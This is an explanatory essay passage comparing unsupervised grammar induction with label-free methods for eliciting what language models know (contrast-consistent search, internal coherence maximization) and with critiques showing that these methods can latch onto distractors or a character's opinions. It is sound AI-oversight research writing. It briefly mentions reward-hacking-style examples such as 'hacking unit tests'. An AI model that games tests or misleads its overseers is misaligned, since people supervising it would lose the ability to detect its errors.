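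Yamaki and colleagues tuned their settings on English and applied them unchanged to ten other languages. Likelihood training gave an average F1 of 46.4 across those languages, compared with 21.3 for right-branching trees and a ceiling of 70.9. In Basque, the holographic PCFG scored 33.7, lower than every other neural PCFG in the comparison.

### Agreement among parsers

If likelihood doesn't show which of several trained parsers is best, agreement among them might. In *Ensemble Distillation for Unsupervised Constituency Parsing*, Shayegh, Cao and colleagues (2023) combined different unsupervised parsers with a method they call tree averaging. For each sentence, it searches for the binary tree that shares the most phrases with the trees the parsers propose. They then trained a single parser on the averaged trees.

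Suppose three parsers analyze "Factory payrolls fell in September" as follows, each getting two of its three smaller phrases right.

| Parser | Proposed tree | Phrases in common with all three trees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (((Factory payrolls) fell) (in September)) | 5 |
| 2 | (Factory (payrolls (fell (in September)))) | 5 |
| 3 | ((Factory payrolls) ((fell in) September)) | 5 |
| None of them | ((Factory payrolls) (fell (in September))) | 6 |

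*Factory payrolls*, *fell in September* and *in September* each occur in two of the proposed trees, so voting on phrases selects the correct tree, even though no parser proposed it. The method works because the parsers' mistakes differ. According to Chen and colleagues, Shayegh's group measured 74 to 75 percent agreement between copies of the same parser trained from different starting points, and 55 to 63 percent between different kinds of parser.

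In *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction*, Kemal and Lieck (2026) used agreement to choose among copies of one model. The model compresses a sentence into a single vector by merging neighboring words step by step, and learns which merges let it reconstruct the sentence. They tested it on sentences of two to eight words from an artificial grammar with 19 words. Copies that differed only in their random start produced grammatically valid trees for anywhere from 1 to 100 percent of new sentences.

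Kemal and Lieck trained 24 copies of the model at a time and ranked each by how often its trees were identical to those of the other copies. Over 96 copies, this ranking correlated at 0.86 with the share of valid trees, which can only be measured if the grammar is known. They combined the trees of the top eight copies and trained a new model on the result. Across seven such groups, using the top eight instead of all 24 raised the average share of valid trees in the combined output from 89 to 93 percent. The weakest group improved from 63 to 89 percent, but one strong group fell from 97 to 87. The combination never beat the best copy in its group, so its benefit was avoiding bad copies without having to identify the best one. Kemal and Lieck chose eight after seeing the scores against the true grammar. When they chose the number on a separate artificial grammar instead, the average fell by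 about five points.

Agreement can correct mistakes that vary from run to run, like the arbitrary choice between left and right branching in Park and Kim's example, but not mistakes that most runs share. Runs that all branch to the right would agree perfectly, and if likelihood favors simple trees in every run, the trees they agree on will be too simple. Combining different kinds of parser is safer because their biases are less likely to coincide. Park and Kim reached 70.2 on English this way.

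## What does this record say about supervising AI systems without labels?

Grammar researchers could always check a parser against a treebank, even one trained without the trees. People who train large language models expect to lose that kind of check on tasks that are becoming too hard for human annotators to judge reliably. Several groups have therefore proposed training objectives that need no labels. Each objective is a proxy for something that nobody measures during training, such as whether an answer is true, much as likelihood was a proxy for good tags and trees.

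### When a hidden variable loses its meaning

*Unsupervised Language Acquisition* (1996) asks whether the grammar that makes a text most probable has the same core structure as the grammar that produced it. In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt raises the same problem for statistical models in general, with AI safety in mind. One of his examples is learning what an expert driver values from how the driver behaves.

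HMM taggers infer a hidden variable z in the usual way, by fitting the model with maximum likelihood and then reading off the probable values of z. Steinhardt writes that, with enough data, this gives the right distribution over z if the model family contains the process that produced the data. If the model is misspecified, z can end up representing something other than what its designer intended.

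He imagines a model that uses a hidden preference to explain which drinks people buy but leaves out the weather. If shops also discount cold drinks in summer, the model will make buyers look more sensitive to price than they are. It can predict purchases well and still be wrong about preferences. More data of the same kind doesn't fix this. A straight line fitted to a parabola has a similar problem, because its slope depends on which part of the curve the data cover.

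Grammar induction adds a qualification: even a correct model family is not enough when several settings inside it tie, as they did for *run*.

Steinhardt suggests judging a hidden variable by how well it predicts across many situations that could have arisen, not only the one that supplied the training data. The variable then has to be right in every respect that any of those situations would reveal. He admits that it is unclear how to train for this, since nobody observes the other situations. Linguists' tests for phrases, and the paraphrases that Chen and colleagues used in training, arguably fit his standard because they show which words stay together when someone rewords a sentence, though this is an inference, not his claim.

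### Consistency as a stand-in for truth

A language model trained to imitate text can repeat a common misconception even when its internal calculations carry information about the right answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to extract that information with a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS). Their group included Steinhardt and Dan Klein, co-designer of the DMV. The method has four steps:

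1. Write each yes–no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
2. Run both versions through the model and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally. Subtract the average of the "Yes" versions from each of them, and do the same for the "No" versions, so that the last word alone doesn't separate the two.
3. Train a probe, a small classifier that turns the activations into a probability p that the statement is true. Training minimizes [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}², averaged over the questions.
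4. Answer "Yes" if the average of p(yes) and 1 − p(no) is above one half.

The squared difference is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, so a probe could minimize it by giving 0.5 to both versions of every question. The minimum term prevents this because it is small only when one of the two probabilities is near zero. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy across five language models and ten sets of questions. Asking the models directly gave 67.2 percent, after an adjustment that made half the answers "Yes", and a probe trained on the correct answers gave 83.7 percent. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions in the prompt, the accuracy of one model's direct answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The CCS loss doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true",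 so they reported the accuracy of whichever assignment scored better. This resembles matching an HMM's numbered states to gold tags.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can reach the best possible CCS loss. The table shows why with four questions, giving p(yes) and p(no) for a probe that tracks the truth and one that tracks whether the question is about an animal.

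| Question | Correct answer | Truth probe | Animal probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Are cats reptiles? | No | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 81? | Yes | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Loss | | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy (percent) | | 100 | 50 |

The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of movie reviews and ran CCS on the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Accuracy at telling positive from negative reviews fell to chance. Many of the 50 probes, which differed only in their random starting values, sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word.

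In a more realistic test, the prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another test, Alice always misclassified texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes gave the same wrong answer as she did on new texts about companies. Probes trained on correct answers worked well in all the experiments, so the activations contained the information that CCS was meant to find.

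Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same trouble. A model predicts internet text better if it represents what many different people believe, and each person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Burns had argued that a model would have only a few features this consistent, so researchers could list them and pick out the right one, but neither side has counted them.

### Labels that predict one another

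Where CCS uses only the agreement between a statement and its negation, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, also ask whether the labels of different examples support each other. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), starts with a pretrained model, one that has only learned to predict text. It looks for a set of labels D that maximizes

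U(D) = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled examples) − number of contradictions

where the model supplies the probabilities and α sets their weight. Suppose the examples are "lying is more harmless than honesty", its reverse, "hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code", and its reverse. Requiring each statement to differ from its reverse leaves four of the sixteen possible labelings. Two of these treat dishonesty alike in both pairs, calling it harmless both times or harmful both times. What the model has learned about the word *harmless* must decide between them.

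The search begins with about eight randomly labeled examples. It repeatedly picks an example, assigns it the most probable label given the other labeled examples, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises. If U falls, it sometimes keeps the change, but less often as the search goes on.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Trained on human-supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school math problems (GSM8K) | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
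| Recognizing common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |
| Guessing the gender of a blog's author | – | 79.7 | 80.5 |

The last column is based on the benchmark's correct labels, except for Alpaca, where it is based on ordinary annotators' labels. On the gender task, people were right only 60 percent of the time. Wen and colleagues also used ICM labels to train an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. An automated judge scored it about the same on average as an assistant trained with human labels, but higher on chat and safety and lower on math and coding.

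They also built a task where ICM should fail. They told the model only to pick the better of two poems, but counted whichever one mentioned the sun as better. ICM did no better than chance. On Alpaca, without the penalty for contradictions, the search almost always gave every example the same label, since identical labels predict each other very well.

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that much simpler methods do nearly as well. Putting examples with random labels in the prompt closed 53 to 93 percent of the gap between using no examples and using correctly labeled ones. Using the model's own answers as examples, with consistency enforced, closed 83 to 100 percent. Increasing the training set from about 2,000 to 30,000 examples raised accuracy by about ten points with correct labels, but the unsupervised methods mostly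 did not improve.

They also found that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA uses the correct labels. It requires answers with the same correct label to get the same predicted label, so one obviously false answer can determine the labels predicted for the others. The 90.9 percent in the table may therefore be too high, much as dictionaries taken from the test corpus inflated tagging scores.

Their attempt to rerun ICM on Alpaca looks like one of Elworthy's early-maximum runs. Label accuracy rose to about 75 percent, then fell to about 46 percent before the search had labeled all 256 examples. They objected to reporting the peak because someone without labels wouldn't know when to stop. They did not report the objective U as accuracy fell, so it's unclear whether the worse labels scored higher on U or the search went wrong.

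In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used harder data. They tested CCS, other probes, and prompting that feeds the model's own answers back in, but not ICM itself. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two math solutions chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. Changing the tense of a solution lowered accuracy by less than two points for most methods. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual correctness.

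Rare categories were also a problem. Canavan and colleagues trained methods to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones. When 99 or 100 percent of the training commands were safe, no method that learned from them ranked a malicious command below a safe one more than 75 percent of the time. A probe trained only on labeled number comparisons did so 87 percent of the time with the larger of two models, but 67 percent with the smaller. Combining several probes helped in some tests but not others. Fabien Roger of Anthropic worked on this study, the reruns and the original ICM paper, so much of the criticism comes from within the same research program.

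### Where the parallel holds and where it weakens

The parallels in this table are inferences from the published results, not conclusions of the papers.

| Method | What training optimizes | What researchers want | Rival that also scores well | Outside knowledge that helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMM trained by EM | Probability of the words | Parts of speech | States that split common tags and merge rare ones | Tag dictionary |
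| PCFG trained on raw text | Probability of the sentences | Linguists' phrases | Phrases like *about the* | Hand-drawn brackets |
| CCS | Consistent, confident answers | Whether a statement is true | Alice's opinion, or a random word | Choice of prompt, and labels to show which side means "true" |
| ICM | Labels that predict each other without contradictions | Correct labels | One label for everything, if nothing forbids it | Consistency rules and the pretrained model's concepts |

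In all four cases, the objective only partly determines the answer, and something outside it determines the rest. But an HMM trained from nearly uniform probabilities starts without parts of speech and has to build its categories from the text. A pretrained model may already represent the concept researchers want, so the objective may only have to select it. ICM also names the concept in its prompt ("more helpful and harmless"), whereas an HMM's states have only numbers. These differences may explain why ICM came close to supervised accuracy on ordinary tasks, which EM taggers without dictionaries never did.

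Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical version of this explanation in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, arguing that the supervision in such methods comes from pretraining. They prove that, when learning from a few labeled examples plus unlabeled ones, preferring mutually predictable answers gives the best worst-case guarantee if the model's prior is as close as possible to the process that produces the correct answers. Their argument for learning with no labels rests partly on a conjecture.

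The guarantee requires the model to be close to the truth, and a similar condition failed for taggers and grammars. Pretraining brings a model close to the text people write, and that text contains shared mistakes. A more capable model may also represent more rival concepts, as Farquhar and colleagues argue, so pretraining could make selecting among them harder as well as easier.

### Three checks from grammar induction

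Researchers working on tagging and parsing developed three checks that could also be used when training language models without labels. This is a suggestion based on the grammar results, not an established procedure.

Liang and Klein's test, which started EM from gold parameters, would need little change to apply to ICM. One would give ICM a fully and correctly labeled set, let it relabel the examples, and record U and accuracy throughout. If U rises while accuracy falls, the objective scores wrong labels above correct ones, and a better search won't help. If both fall, the search is at fault. Wen and colleagues tried correct, random and entirely wrong labels for the few examples that begin the search, and the wrong ones lowered accuracy only moderately. That shows the search can recover from a bad start, but not whether it would move away from a fully correct labeling. For CCS, one could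 start from a probe trained on correct answers and continue training with the unsupervised loss.

Burns and colleagues trained CCS ten times and kept the probe with the lowest loss. This helps only if finished runs with lower loss also tend to be more accurate, and for neural grammars the correlation between likelihood and parsing accuracy was close to zero. A small labeled sample can test this, but its precision is limited. With 100 labeled examples, an accuracy of 80 percent has a standard error of four points, and with eight runs a correlation must exceed about 0.7 to be clearly different from zero. Shi and colleagues' work on parsers suggests also training a supervised model on the same 100 examples, since it may work better.

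**Comparing random starts** needs no labels. If several runs reach nearly the same objective but label the examples differently, the objective has not determined the answer. In the test with Alice and the companies, about half the probes gave the correct answer and half gave Alice's, so two probes picked at random would disagree about half the time on those texts. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because every run can make the same mistake. To catch shared mistakes, Farquhar and colleagues recommend adding a known distraction, such as "Banana" or "Shed", and measuring whether the method predicts the distraction instead.

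The gold start and the correlation both require correct answers, so researchers can use them only on tasks that people can still judge. A method that passes on those tasks might fail on harder ones where some other feature is more prominent than the truth. Canavan and colleagues warn that such a failure could go unnoticed until it causes serious harm, because nobody would have the labels needed to detect it.
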